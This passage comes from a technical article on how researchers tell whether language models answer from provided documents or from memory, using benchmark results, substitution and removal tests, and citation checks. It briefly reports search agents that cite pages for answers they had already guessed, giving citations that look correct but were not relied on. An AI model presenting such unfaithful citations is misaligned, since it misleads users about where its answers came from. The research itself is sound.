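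| Claude 1.3 | 48.3 | 76.1 | 58.3 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.56 |

With the gold passage fifth, the four models' accuracies are within five points of each other, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's is the highest. Its recovered share of 0.16 is by far the lowest, because it could already answer more than half of the questions from memory. With 2,655 questions, sampling error could move that share by about 0.08 either way, too little to change the ranking. With twenty documents and the gold passage tenth, its accuracy is 53.8 percent and its recovered share is −0.07.

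### The same questions under four conditions

Xia calls this ratio ONCU, short for "oracle-reference normalized context utilization". In Xia's experiment, every model answered each question four times: with no documents, with the full set of passages, with three chunks that a keyword-based retriever picked from that set, and with only the gold passages. The scoring and answer format stayed the same. The passages had neutral labels, so only their content showed which were gold.

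The five open-weight models, which have 8 to 24 billion parameters, each answered 900 questions in four conditions, giving 18,000 answers. The questions include 200 synthetic ones and two sets of multi-hop questions based on Wikipedia, 200 from HotpotQA and 500 from 2WikiMultiHopQA (2Wiki below). The table shows the average F1 in each condition, followed by the recovered shares.

| Questions | Model | No documents | All passages | Retrieved chunks | Gold only | Recovered share, all passages | Recovered share, retrieved |
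|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| | Qwen3-14B | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| | Gemma 3 12B | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.02 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
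| | Qwen3-14B | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| | Gemma 3 12B | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| 2Wiki | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| | Qwen3-14B | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| | Gemma 3 12B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
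| | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.31 |

The recovered shares cannot be calculated exactly from the F1 scores beside them. Xia sorted the questions into groups by features such as question type, calculated a share for each group, set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, and averaged the results. Gemma's recovered share with all passages on 2Wiki is 0.37 by this method, but 0.48 when calculated from its overall F1 scores.

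On 2Wiki, Gemma and Qwen2.5 have almost the same F1 with all passages (0.54 and 0.55), but Gemma recovered a much smaller share of the available improvement because its F1 without documents was higher (0.31 against 0.19). Shares calculated from the overall scores differ less, but Gemma's is still lower (0.48 against 0.62).

The synthetic questions are about invented facts, so the closed-book scores are close to zero and the recovered share nearly equals the F1. All five models answered well from a few chunks but much less well from the full input of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. Taken at face value, this means the surrounding text greatly lowered their scores.

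A longer version of the synthetic test gives a reason for caution. It had 3,200 questions, and the evidence appeared equally often in each tenth of the input. The recovered shares with the full input were as follows:

| Model | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

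For inputs of 8,000 tokens or more, multiplying the share by the input length gives between about 4,300 and 5,200 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen3 recovered everything when the evidence was in the last tenth of the input, half when it was in the tenth before that, and nothing when it came earlier. Software that passed only the last 5,000 tokens or so of each prompt to the model would produce this pattern.

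Xia set the context window to 32,768 tokens, which should have prevented truncation, though an extreme preference for recent text could produce similar results. But Qwen3 also answered 76 percent of a separate set of synthetic questions correctly, with inputs split equally among lengths from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. A model that could use only the last 5,000 tokens should get about half of them right if the needed facts were spread evenly. The main synthetic scores could have the same problem, so they are weak evidence of how well these models read long inputs. The HotpotQA results show no sign of it, since models given all the passages scored nearly as well as they did with only the gold passages.

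### Why the full text beat retrieval on the multi-hop questions

On HotpotQA and 2Wiki, every model scored 0.10 to 0.22 higher in F1 with all the passages than with the retrieved chunks. Xia calculated intervals for three of the models, and none includes zero. A repeat with 500 HotpotQA questions gave similar scores.

The main reason is that the retriever often missed a gold passage. Its three chunks covered every gold passage for 54 percent of the HotpotQA questions and 37 percent of the 2Wiki questions. Multi-hop questions are hard for a keyword-based retriever because the second passage may share few words with the question. If a question asks where the director of a certain film was born, the passage about the director may not mention the film. When the model gets the full set of passages, both are in the input.

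Retrieving 16 chunks instead of three raised coverage to 75 percent on HotpotQA and 52 percent on 2Wiki, where a neural retriever reached 76 percent. It also increased the share of distractors among the keyword retriever's passages on HotpotQA from 9 to 46 percent.

Xia then added a reranker, a second model that scores each candidate chunk against the question, and used it to select up to 24 chunks from as many as 128 candidates. This removed most of the difference. In the best reranked setting for each model, F1 was at most 0.06 below the score with all passages, and Llama scored slightly higher on HotpotQA with the reranked chunks (0.657 against 0.649). Picking the best of seven settings after seeing the results slightly overstates the reranker's benefit. Still, the original gap reflects the retriever's three-chunk limit more than a weakness of retrieval in general.

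### Where the ratio misleads

The recovered share is not meaningful when the gold-only score is no higher than the closed-book score. This happened in 9 or 10 of the 38 HotpotQA groups for the three models that Xia examined most closely, and Xia left those groups out of the average. All of them contained comparison questions, such as which of two people was born first. These often name both possible answers, so a model without documents has a good chance of guessing right. Closed-book F1 in these groups was 0.70 to 0.78.

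The excluded groups were also small, with 13 to 16 questions per model in total and fewer than two per group on average, so a single lucky guess could disqualify a group. With 500 questions, only 3 to 8 of 46 groups failed the test.

The recovered share is also unstable when the gold passages raise the score only slightly. If a model scores 0.80 without documents, 0.82 with all the documents and 0.84 with only the gold passages, the recovered share is 0.5. Two more correct answers per hundred with all the documents would raise it to 1.0.

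The gold-only score isn't an upper limit either, since Qwen2.5 scored 0.98 on the synthetic questions with retrieved chunks and 0.90 with the gold passages. Gold passages can leave out text that might help, such as a neighbouring sentence, another name for the same person, or a second statement of the same fact.

*RECON* (Arya, 2026) provides a clearer case with stronger models. The benchmark consists of questions about invented criminal, medical and financial case files, each 50,000 to 100,000 tokens long. Its oracle setting supplies the structured data behind the case file, including every event and what depends on it, rather than gold passages. On questions about when things happened and in what order, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.35 with this data and 0.49 with the ordinary case file, and GPT-5.1 scored 0.33 and 0.43. Arya explains that the structured data leaves out narrative detail that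 these questions are about.

The same oracle can give the model too much help on other questions. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-5.1 answered 20.3 percent of questions correctly from the case file and 53.7 percent from the structured data. The structured data show which conclusions rest on which evidence, so the model has less reasoning to do as well as less searching. The surrounding text in the case file therefore doesn't explain the whole difference between the two scores.

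The recovered share also doesn't show how individual answers changed. Suppose a model answers 56 of 100 questions correctly without documents, 88 with the gold passages and 61 with ten documents. With the ten documents, it may have kept all 56 correct answers and gained five, or lost 20 and gained 25. The recovered share is 0.16 in both cases. Comparing the answers question by question would tell these cases apart, though it wouldn't show where the model got an answer that was right both with and without the documents.

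Comparisons between models are less reliable than comparisons within one. GPT-3.5-Turbo could answer 56 percent of the questions in *Lost in the Middle* from memory, so its recovered share depends on the other 44 percent, which are probably about more obscure facts. MPT-30B-Instruct could answer fewer from memory, so its remaining questions were probably easier. Xia uses the ratio to compare ways of supplying the evidence to one model on one task.

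### How much models answer without the documents

The closed-book score can be high when the documents are famous. In *NovelQA*, Wang, Ning and colleagues (2024) asked models 2,305 questions about 89 English novels, most of them in the public domain, both with and without the novel. The percentages below are for models of that time.

| Model | Answer format | Without the novel | With the novel | Gain (points) |
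|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Multiple choice | 60.9 | 71.8 | 10.9 |
| GPT-4 | Written answer | 34.3 | 46.9 | 12.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | Multiple choice | 51.8 | 66.8 | 15.1 |
| Claude 2.1 | Written answer | 22.4 | 46.0 | 23.7 |

When given the novel, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 scored within one point of each other on written answers, but the text improved Claude 2.1's score almost twice as much as GPT-4's. Their context windows may explain part of this difference. The novels average over 200,000 tokens, and the researchers cut off the end of any that didn't fit, so GPT-4, with a window of 128,000 tokens, missed more of the text. In multiple choice, random guessing among the four options would score 25 percent.

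Students who knew the books scored 90 percent on a sample of NovelQA's written-answer questions, so the questions were answerable. But NovelQA doesn't test models on only the relevant passages, so its scores can't be used to calculate what share of the gain from those passages models keep when given the whole book.

Models can answer some questions correctly without the documents, even when the documents are invented. Arya gave all 1,604 RECON questions to GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash without the case files and told them to abstain if they were unsure. At least two of the three models answered correctly on 190 questions (11.8 percent), which Arya then removed from the benchmark. The cases were invented, so the models could not have remembered them and must have guessed, perhaps helped by the wording of the options or by what usually happens in such cases.

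Luck explains only some of this. If three models guessed independently on a question with six options and one right answer, at least two would be right about 7 percent of the time. Only 392 of the 1,604 questions had that format, so about 29 would get two or more correct answers by chance.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate model with the full case files, answered 22.4 percent of the remaining 1,414 questions correctly. If the 190 removed questions had been kept and it had answered them all correctly, its accuracy would have been about 32 percent. The choice of models affects which questions a filter like this removes, since a question that only one of the three could answer stays in. SagaScale's stricter rule removes a question if even one model answers it correctly.

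FanOutQA has no filter of this kind. Newer models may well answer more of its questions from memory than the seven models in the 2024 study did, because the development set has been public since then and Wikipedia is a common source of training text.

For most models, nobody outside the developer can check whether an answer was in the training data. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) avoided this problem in *NanoKnow* by testing nanochat, a family of small models trained on a public collection of 97 million web documents. They searched the collection for the answers to 3,610 Google search questions and 10,570 questions from SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia. A language model then checked whether each matching document really answered the question. About 66 percent of the Google questions and 71 percent of the SQuAD questions had an answer in the training text.

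Models often failed to recall answers that were in their training text. On the Google questions with such answers, models with about 2 billion parameters answered 22 to 28 percent correctly from memory, according to a judge model. When they were given a passage from the training text, they answered 48 to 53 percent correctly. Accuracy from memory was more than twice as high when the answer appeared in more than 50 training documents as when it appeared in one to five. The smallest models, with 561 million parameters, answered less than 2 percent correctly from memory.

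Gu and colleagues also separated reading from recall more cleanly than a closed-book test alone can. On SQuAD questions with no answer in the training text, the official 1.9-billion-parameter model's exact-match accuracy was 1.5 percent without documents and 55.4 percent with the right passage. Nearly all of that gain must come from the passage. On questions with an answer in the training text, its accuracy rose from 11.4 to 67.2 percent. The gains were similar, at 54 and 56 points, so for this model, subtracting the closed-book score gives a sensible estimate of the passage's contribution on average.

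The model was also about 12 points more accurate on the second group when it was given the passage. Memory may have helped it interpret the passage, or questions about well-covered subjects may be easier to answer from a passage. The two groups contain different questions, so the comparison can't separate these explanations.

### Why subtracting the closed-book score is imperfect

Subtracting the closed-book score assumes that it measures what the model would contribute from memory when it has documents. That is doubtful if the model often declines to answer without them, as GPT-4 did on FanOutQA. Suppose a model knows 30 percent of the answers but declines to give half of those when it has no documents, so its closed-book score is 15 percent. If it scores 60 percent with all the documents and 80 percent with only the gold passages, its recovered share is 0.69. With a baseline of 30 percent,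 the share would be 0.60. Researchers can tell models always to give their best guess, but then lucky guesses raise the baseline.

Irrelevant documents can also interfere with a model's memory. Gu and colleagues tested one nanochat model that had seen the answers to all the Google questions in training. Its accuracy on those questions fell from 22.6 percent with no documents to 19.4 percent with a single irrelevant passage. A baseline with irrelevant text may therefore be fairer than one with no text, at least for a small model.

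The choice of baseline has a modest effect here. The model scored 49.2 percent with the answer passage alone, 44.7 percent with one distractor after it and 37.8 percent with four. Between one distractor and four, the recovered share falls from 0.83 to 0.57 with the closed-book baseline, and from 0.85 to 0.62 if the baseline is the score with one irrelevant passage.

A harder problem is that a document may prompt a model to recall something it had already memorized. Suppose a model has memorized how many Nobel laureates each Ivy League university has but not which four universities have the lowest endowments. It fails the question in the closed-book setting. In the evidence-provided setting, the documents name the four universities, so the model can supply all four numbers from memory without finding them in the text. Subtracting the closed-book score then attributes the whole improvement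 to the documents. A gold-only test has the same weakness because the gold passages also name the universities. If the article on Cornell gave a different number of laureates from the one the model had memorized, the answer would show whether the model had used the article or its memory.

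## Changing or removing documents to see whether the answer changes

An answer depended on a document if the model would have answered differently had the document stated a different fact or been missing. Averages over many questions, such as the recovered share, can't show this for a single answer, so researchers have to ask the question again with the document changed or removed.

Suppose three models receive Cornell's article, which puts its number of Nobel laureates at 62, and all three answer 62. A researcher repeats the question with the number in the article changed to 58, and then without the article:

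| Cornell's article | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| Gives 58 | 58 | 62 | 58 |
| Missing | Declines | 62 | 62 |

An ordinary benchmark uses only the first row, so all three models get full marks. Model A needed the article, while Model B answered from memory or another document. Model C took the number from the article but could also recall it, so changing the number in the article changes its answer but removing the article does not.

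In symbols, let $f(q, D)$ be the model's answer to question $q$ given the documents $D$. The answer depended on passage $d$ if

$$f(q, D) \neq f(q, D')$$

where $D'$ is the same set of documents with $d$ changed or removed. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs can differ even when the documents are the same. Researchers either switch this randomness off or compare how probable an answer is with each set.

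### Replacing the right answer with a wrong one

In a substitution test, researchers find the passage with the answer, replace the answer with a wrong one of the same kind, such as another city, and ask the question again. The usual summary is the memorization ratio, which *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) defines as

$$M = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is the number of questions for which the model gave the original answer, and $p_s$ the number for which it gave the substitute. If a model gives the original answer 12 times, the substitute 68 times and something else 20 times, the ratio is 12/(12 + 68), or 0.15. Unless the model knew the original answer, a low ratio doesn't show that the text overrode its memory.

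Recent models nearly always follow a single false sentence in the prompt. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about creative works. In the first test, each prompt contained a false statement, such as the wrong director for a film, followed by the question. In the second, the model answered without the statement, then received it as a new source that contradicted its answer. In the third, which used 100 of the questions, the model was told to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer, in percent.

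| Model | False sentence first | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 63 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 41 |

(The last column comes from the paper's results by how well known each subject is. Its headline rates are higher, apparently because they leave out responses that matched neither answer.)

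Without the false sentence, the models answered only 40 to 62 percent of the questions correctly, so in many cases they had no correct memory to override. But Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini also followed the false sentence 97 to 99 percent of the time on the 150 questions about the best-known subjects, so they clearly can use text that contradicts what they learned. These results don't show whether they would do so if the sentence were somewhere in 172,000 tokens of articles, because here it came right before the question.

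Small changes to the prompt can reverse the result, at least in smaller models. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters a false statement about a country's capital and then asked for the capital. Rewording the question changed how often a model answered from memory by up to 95 percentage points (the abstract gives 80). Pythia 2.8B followed the false statement 29 percent of the time, but 93 percent when 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells separated the statement from the question. The same kind of text lowered the rate by up to 28 points in some Qwen3 models and up to 39 points in some Ministral models. Irrelevant text can therefore affect whether a model uses a document as well as whether it finds the right sentence, and the direction of the effect depends on the model.

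Fouilhé and colleagues also show why the closed-book baseline matters. Several small models couldn't name any book's author correctly when the prompt contained no false statement. The same models almost never gave the real author when the prompt named a false one, which would look like perfect reliance on the text if the baseline hadn't been measured.

Rejecting a false passage can be reasonable. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), an early substitution study, researchers tested a model on questions similar to those in its training data. When they replaced a number or date with a name or other text, the model kept the original answer at least 83 percent of the time. A passage that gives a person's name where the question calls for a date is obviously faulty. Jeripity Venkata found subtler errors among the sentences that Llama rejected. One sentence named John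 Farrow as director of *Breaking Bad*, which first aired decades after his death.

With several documents, the original answer may also remain in a passage that the researchers did not alter. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) tested a model that reads many retrieved passages. When only some of the passages contained the substitute answer, the model tended to give the original one. When the researchers altered every passage, about 2 to 15 percent of the model's answers still came from memory. Only the test with every passage altered gives good evidence of memory, because in the other test the unaltered passages still supported the original answer.

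### Rewriting a whole document with invented names

Changing everything consistently can avoid implausible or half-altered documents. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) did this in *MemoReason* with the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects. They replaced people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones, following rules that kept the text coherent. For example, if an article reports fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers must also add up. Events stay in the same order, and lifespans stay realistic. Each article has 12 questions and ten invented versions, giving 12,000 invented question-and-document pairs.

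All nine models did worse on the invented versions of the articles when the question required reasoning and the answer changed with the names and numbers. Their scores fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points, and none of the 95 percent intervals included zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest overall accuracy, which fell from 95.7 percent on the real articles to 92.3 percent on the invented ones.

Tighidet and colleagues found little sign that the loss came from models recalling the real answers. Only 1.0 to 3.2 percent of the wrong answers to reasoning questions matched the answer from the real article. Familiar names seem to help models reason about a text without supplying the answer directly. Part of the loss could also come from the replacements, since an unfamiliar name may be harder to track through a document and a new number may be harder to calculate with.

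Accuracy generally fell as the researchers replaced up to about half of the names and numbers, then partly recovered as they replaced the rest. A document that mixes real and invented facts contradicts what the model learned in training about the names that remain, whereas a fully invented document contains fewer such contradictions. Substitution tests that change one fact in an otherwise true article therefore measure how models handle text that contradicts their training, which may differ from how they process ordinary documents.

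### Removing passages

A removal test doesn't require writing a believable falsehood. The simplest version deletes one passage at a time and measures how much less probable the original answer becomes. This takes seven extra runs for seven articles, but about 670 for the chunks in an average FanOutQA evidence set, with each run on almost the full input.

Deleting one passage can miss dependence when another contains the same fact. Suppose two passages both give Cornell's number of laureates, and either is enough for the model to answer. Removing one changes nothing, so neither seems to matter. To get around this, researchers can remove random subsets and fit a linear model to the results, as the attribution tool ContextCite does:

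$$P(\text{original answer}) \approx b + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if passage $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing, and $b$ is a constant. The weight $w_i$ estimates how much passage $i$ raises the probability of the answer, averaged over many combinations of the other passages. The table compares the two methods on invented probabilities, with each passage present in half of the random subsets.

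| | Either passage is enough | Both passages are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer with both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| With only one | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| With neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Loss from removing one of the two | 0 | 0.8 |
| Weight of each passage from random subsets | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Testing random subsets of the passages reveals dependence that single removals miss. But the weights are the same in both columns, so on their own they don't show whether the passages duplicate each other or are both needed. Comparing the weights with the effect of single removals distinguishes the two cases. In fan-out questions, the passages are often both needed. For example, a model needs both the Ivy League article and Cornell's own.

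*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports a removal test on search agents, which are models that search over many rounds before answering. The questions come from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web-search questions. The test used a version with a fixed document library, in which the documents that support each answer are labeled. The researchers removed all the supporting documents and left the irrelevant and misleading ones. The agents could search as usual. A question counted as solved if any of four attempts was right.

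Six models correctly answered an average of 26.1 percent of the questions with no search tool and 6.2 percent when they could search the library without its supporting documents. Every model scored lower when it could search this library, and MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5 to 8.0 percent.

This result also shows how much the estimated value of documents can depend on the comparison. MiniMax solved about 73 percent of BrowseComp questions with its normal search tools, which is 28.5 points above its score without tools and about 65 points above its score without the supporting documents. The comparison is rough because the normal search set-up was different, but most of the gap between the two estimates comes from the documents that remained after the supporting ones were removed. They distracted MiniMax from answers it could give from memory, much as a single irrelevant passage lowered recall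 in Gu and colleagues' small model.

The researchers conclude that agents mainly use search to confirm their own guesses and do badly when they find no confirmation. Some of the lost answers may reflect reasonable caution, since an agent has some reason to drop a guess when a long search turns up no support for it. The scores don't separate agents that gave up a correct guess from those that adopted a wrong answer from a misleading document.

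### Supplying documents that lack the answer

If the documents lack a needed fact, a model can decline to answer, recall the fact or guess. Joren and colleagues found that leading models often answered correctly from insufficient context, so they often do not decline. When a question is about real facts, we can't tell from a correct answer alone whether the model recalled the fact or guessed it.

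Invented facts remove this ambiguity. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LongBioBench, a benchmark built from computer-generated biographies. Each gives an invented person's birthdate, birthplace, hobby, university, major and city of work. An input of 128,000 tokens holds about 1,250 biographies, and a typical question asks for one person's hobby. The researchers tested two models without the biographies, and both failed the task, as expected.

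For the insufficient-document test, Yang and colleagues asked each question twice, once with the full set of biographies and once with the sentence that gives the answer removed. A model got credit only if it answered correctly the first time and declined the second, so a model that always answers or always declines scores zero. This test comes very close to the definition of dependence, because a model passes only if removing that one sentence changes its response in the right way.

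This test and a citation test make up the benchmark's trustworthiness tests. None of the 18 models, from 2024 and 2025, scored above 90 percent on them. GPT-4o was the best at finding facts and reasoning about them but ranked lower on trustworthiness. Scores on almost all the benchmark's tests fell as inputs grew from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens.

A model can become less likely to decline unanswerable questions as its context window is extended. Yang and colleagues tested copies of Qwen2.5-7B saved while its developers were extending its window from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens. The model quickly got better at finding facts in 32,000-token inputs, then levelled off. As the training went on, it got worse at declining to answer when the fact was missing and at citing the right biography. Later training in following instructions may reverse some of this decline.

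MemoReason also includes questions that the article doesn't answer. If models fill such gaps from memory, they should decline more often when the names are invented, because they have nothing to recall. But on reasoning questions, the change in correct refusals ranged from a 5.5-point loss to a 4.2-point gain, and most of the changes were too small to distinguish from zero.

### Questions about invented or very recent facts

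When memory can't supply the fact, a correct answer must come from the text or from guessing. But the test also needs the fact to resemble the text around it. Yang and colleagues moved the biographies needed for each question into a collection of unrelated essays. On the simplest task, Qwen2.5-7B-1M, which has a million-token window, scored 7.9 points lower when the biographies were among other biographies than when they were among essays. On harder tasks the gap was 28.3 and 88.9 points. A model can therefore appear to use long inputs well because the evidence stands out, even if it would struggle to find the same fact among similar ones.

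Very recent facts allow a more realistic test because the documents are real. The *LiveBrowseComp* benchmark has 335 questions, each depending on at least one little-known fact from the 90 days before the benchmark was built. The facts cover subjects such as software flaws, films, sports matches and earthquakes. Reviewers discarded questions that were answerable from older pages or that any of three people solved within 30 minutes.

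Without search, all eleven models answered fewer than 2 percent of the questions correctly. With search, they scored between 28.0 percent (MiniMax M2.5) and 43.2 percent (GPT-5.4). Nearly all of these correct answers must therefore have depended on something the models found through search.

The same models scored between 51.4 and 77.3 percent on the original BrowseComp questions, and each scored 14 to 36 points lower on the recent ones (the abstract gives a drop of roughly 25 to 40). The recent questions do not seem harder in general, because people with web access solved 31 percent of them and 30 percent of the older ones. Memory is therefore a likely reason for much of the difference, though an agent's search tools may have more trouble than a person finding recent and obscure pages.

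The ranking of the models changed too. GLM 5.1 was 16.6 points ahead of DeepSeek v3.2 on BrowseComp and 3.7 points behind it on the recent questions. The reported rank correlation between the two benchmarks is 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese version. With eleven models, the approximate 95 percent interval around 0.74 runs from 0.25 to 0.93, so the difference between these correlations could be due to chance.

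### Whether citations show where an answer came from

Many systems attach citations to their answers. A citation is correct if the cited passage supports the answer, and faithful if the answer depended on that passage. Model B in the opening example could answer 62 from memory and cite Cornell's article. The citation would be correct because the article contains that number, but it would not be faithful because the model would have given the same answer without the article.

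Checking the cited article can't show whether the model relied on it, so a researcher would have to change the number in the article and run the question again. If the model still answers 62 and still cites the article, the citation was not faithful.

Citation tests usually measure only whether a citation is correct, not whether it is faithful, meaning that the model used the cited document to answer. LongBioBench numbers its biographies and checks whether the model gives the number of the right one. Because the facts are invented, a model can hardly answer from memory and add the citation afterwards, so a correct citation is nearly always faithful. When the documents are about well-known facts, a correct citation can be unfaithful. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LastingBench*, found that GPT-4o answered 41 percent of HotpotQA questions correctly without documents. If given the documents,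 it could have cited a gold passage for any of those answers without needing it. The 41 percent shows how often unfaithful citations are possible, but not how often they occur.

Search agents can often cite a page for an answer they had already guessed. In the *LiveBrowseComp* tests, more than half of each model's search queries used information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a search result. When a search returned supporting evidence, four models used it in their reasoning or answer within the next three rounds only 25 to 32 percent of the time.

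An agent's final answer can depend on a page that confirms a guess it made from memory, if a different answer there would have made the agent drop the guess. The query counts do not test this, because the researchers would have had to alter the page to find out.

A model can cite the right passage and still misread it. In tests by Sourati and colleagues, two Gemini models often cited the correct page but took the wrong number from it.

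### Benchmarks and models that rely less on memory

Fang and colleagues tried to revise older benchmarks so that answering the questions would again require the documents. They used DeepSeek-R1 to flag questions that a model might answer from memory. They flagged a question if the model answered it without documents, failed when the wording changed, or gave the original answer to a version with a contradictory meaning. In four benchmarks, 61 to 81 percent of the questions were flagged. DeepSeek-R1 then located the passages needed for each answer, and the researchers replaced them with versions that support a different answer.

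Most models scored lower on the rewritten questions, especially those from HotpotQA, where GPT-4o's exact match fell from 0.69 to 0.45 and DeepSeek-V3's from 0.72 to 0.42. Fang and colleagues attribute the losses to memorization, but a comparison in their study makes the size of that effect uncertain. Ten models averaged 0.60 on the original HotpotQA questions, 0.45 when the new answer was a random alternative, and 0.41 when the researchers chose the rewrite meant to contradict the model's knowledge most strongly.

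Most of the fall therefore came from rewriting of any kind. Models may have relied on memory, since any new answer makes the memorized one wrong, or the rewriting may have been flawed. If the rewrite missed a passage containing the old answer, the documents contradict each other, and a careful reader could choose either answer. The scores alone don't show whether models gave the old answer or made a new mistake. MemoReason counted old answers and found few, but its documents are shorter and people checked its questions and rules.

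Rewriting can also make questions easier, as when Qwen2.5-7B's exact match on MuSiQue rose from 0.23 to 0.33. The method for flagging questions is also noisy, since rewording a question without changing its meaning changed models' exact match by between −0.33 and +0.17.

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, changed the model instead of the documents by masking names in its training text. They used software to find the names and replaced every mention of a particular name in a document with the same placeholder, such as "PERSON184", so the model could learn how sentences work without learning who did what. The software caught about 87 percent of the names. For each masked model, they trained a standard one with the same design on the same text with the names left in. They then trained both further on each test's own examples. The table shows accuracy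 in percent for the pair with 1.7 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training text.

| Test | Standard model | Model trained on masked names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA (short factual questions), closed-book | 33.8 | 3.7 |
| SQuAD, closed-book | 27.5 | 1.9 |
| LAMA, with context | 38.9 | 45.6 |
| SQuAD, with context | 49.8 | 56.7 |
| Google search questions, with context | 25.9 | 30.6 |

The closed-book scores are less informative than they look, because the system masks names in the question too. A model asked where "PERSON1" was born couldn't recall the answer even if it had stored the fact. The gains with context are better evidence that masking helps, but they could also come from the placeholders, which mark each name and its type and so make candidate answers easier to find in a passage.

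Masking also improved results with imperfect evidence. In a test with retrieved Wikipedia passages, two models trained on 10 billion tokens were compared on the Google questions. The masked model scored 44.9 percent and the standard one 35.7 percent. The masked model declined to answer 19 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for the standard one. When the models could decide for themselves whether to search, masking cut the rate of unsupported answers on these questions from 21.5 to 13.2 percent. Cohen and colleagues trained models of at most 3 billion parameters, so it isn't known whether masking would help a model the size of current commercial ones, or how much it would hurt performance on tasks that need general knowledge.

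### When a model should not follow its documents

A model with no stored facts has nothing to check a false document against. That may be acceptable for summarising a contract, where the contract is the source of truth, but it is a weakness when the documents come from the open web.

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, therefore varied which source the model was supposed to use. They selected facts that each model consistently affirmed, wrote multiple-choice questions about them, and supplied a passage that agreed with the fact, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For a question about the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the cause given might be Mars's gravity in a plausible passage and a dance party in an absurd one.

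GPT-5.2 still relied on the passage when instructed to use its own knowledge. It answered 89.2 percent of the questions correctly when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8 percent when the passage was absurd, and only 33.7 percent when the passage plausibly contradicted it. When instructed to use only the passage, the model still relied on its own knowledge, scoring about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with ones that agreed with what it knew.

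These results look very different from Jeripity Venkata's, where GPT-5.5 followed only 5 of 100 false sentences when told to use its own knowledge and essentially all of them when told to use the document. The two studies used different models and different tests. Jeripity Venkata used single sentences and warned the model that the document might contain errors. Sun and colleagues used full passages, and their plausible contradictions came from datasets of questions with more than one acceptable answer. A model that switches to a well-supported alternative on such a question has not clearly made a mistake, even if the test counts it as one.

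Some questions require a model to accept a changed fact from a document and work out the consequences using general knowledge. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, found that models often relied only on memory in multi-hop questions of this kind. Further training on such questions often did not fix the problem and could damage the models' existing knowledge.

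## Evidence from inside the model

Changing a document can show that an answer did not depend on it, but it can't show whether the model failed to locate the document or located it and did not use it. To distinguish these cases, researchers measure the model's internal calculations. This requires access to the model's weights, so nearly all of this work uses open-weight models, most of them small, and the results may not hold for the largest commercial models.

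### Why extra text can dilute attention

Almost all current language models are transformers, which process text in a series of layers. Within each layer, components called attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head scores every earlier token by how well it matches what the current token is looking for, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average:

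$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of token $i$, $w_i$ is its weight, and $v_i$ is a list of numbers that carries its information.

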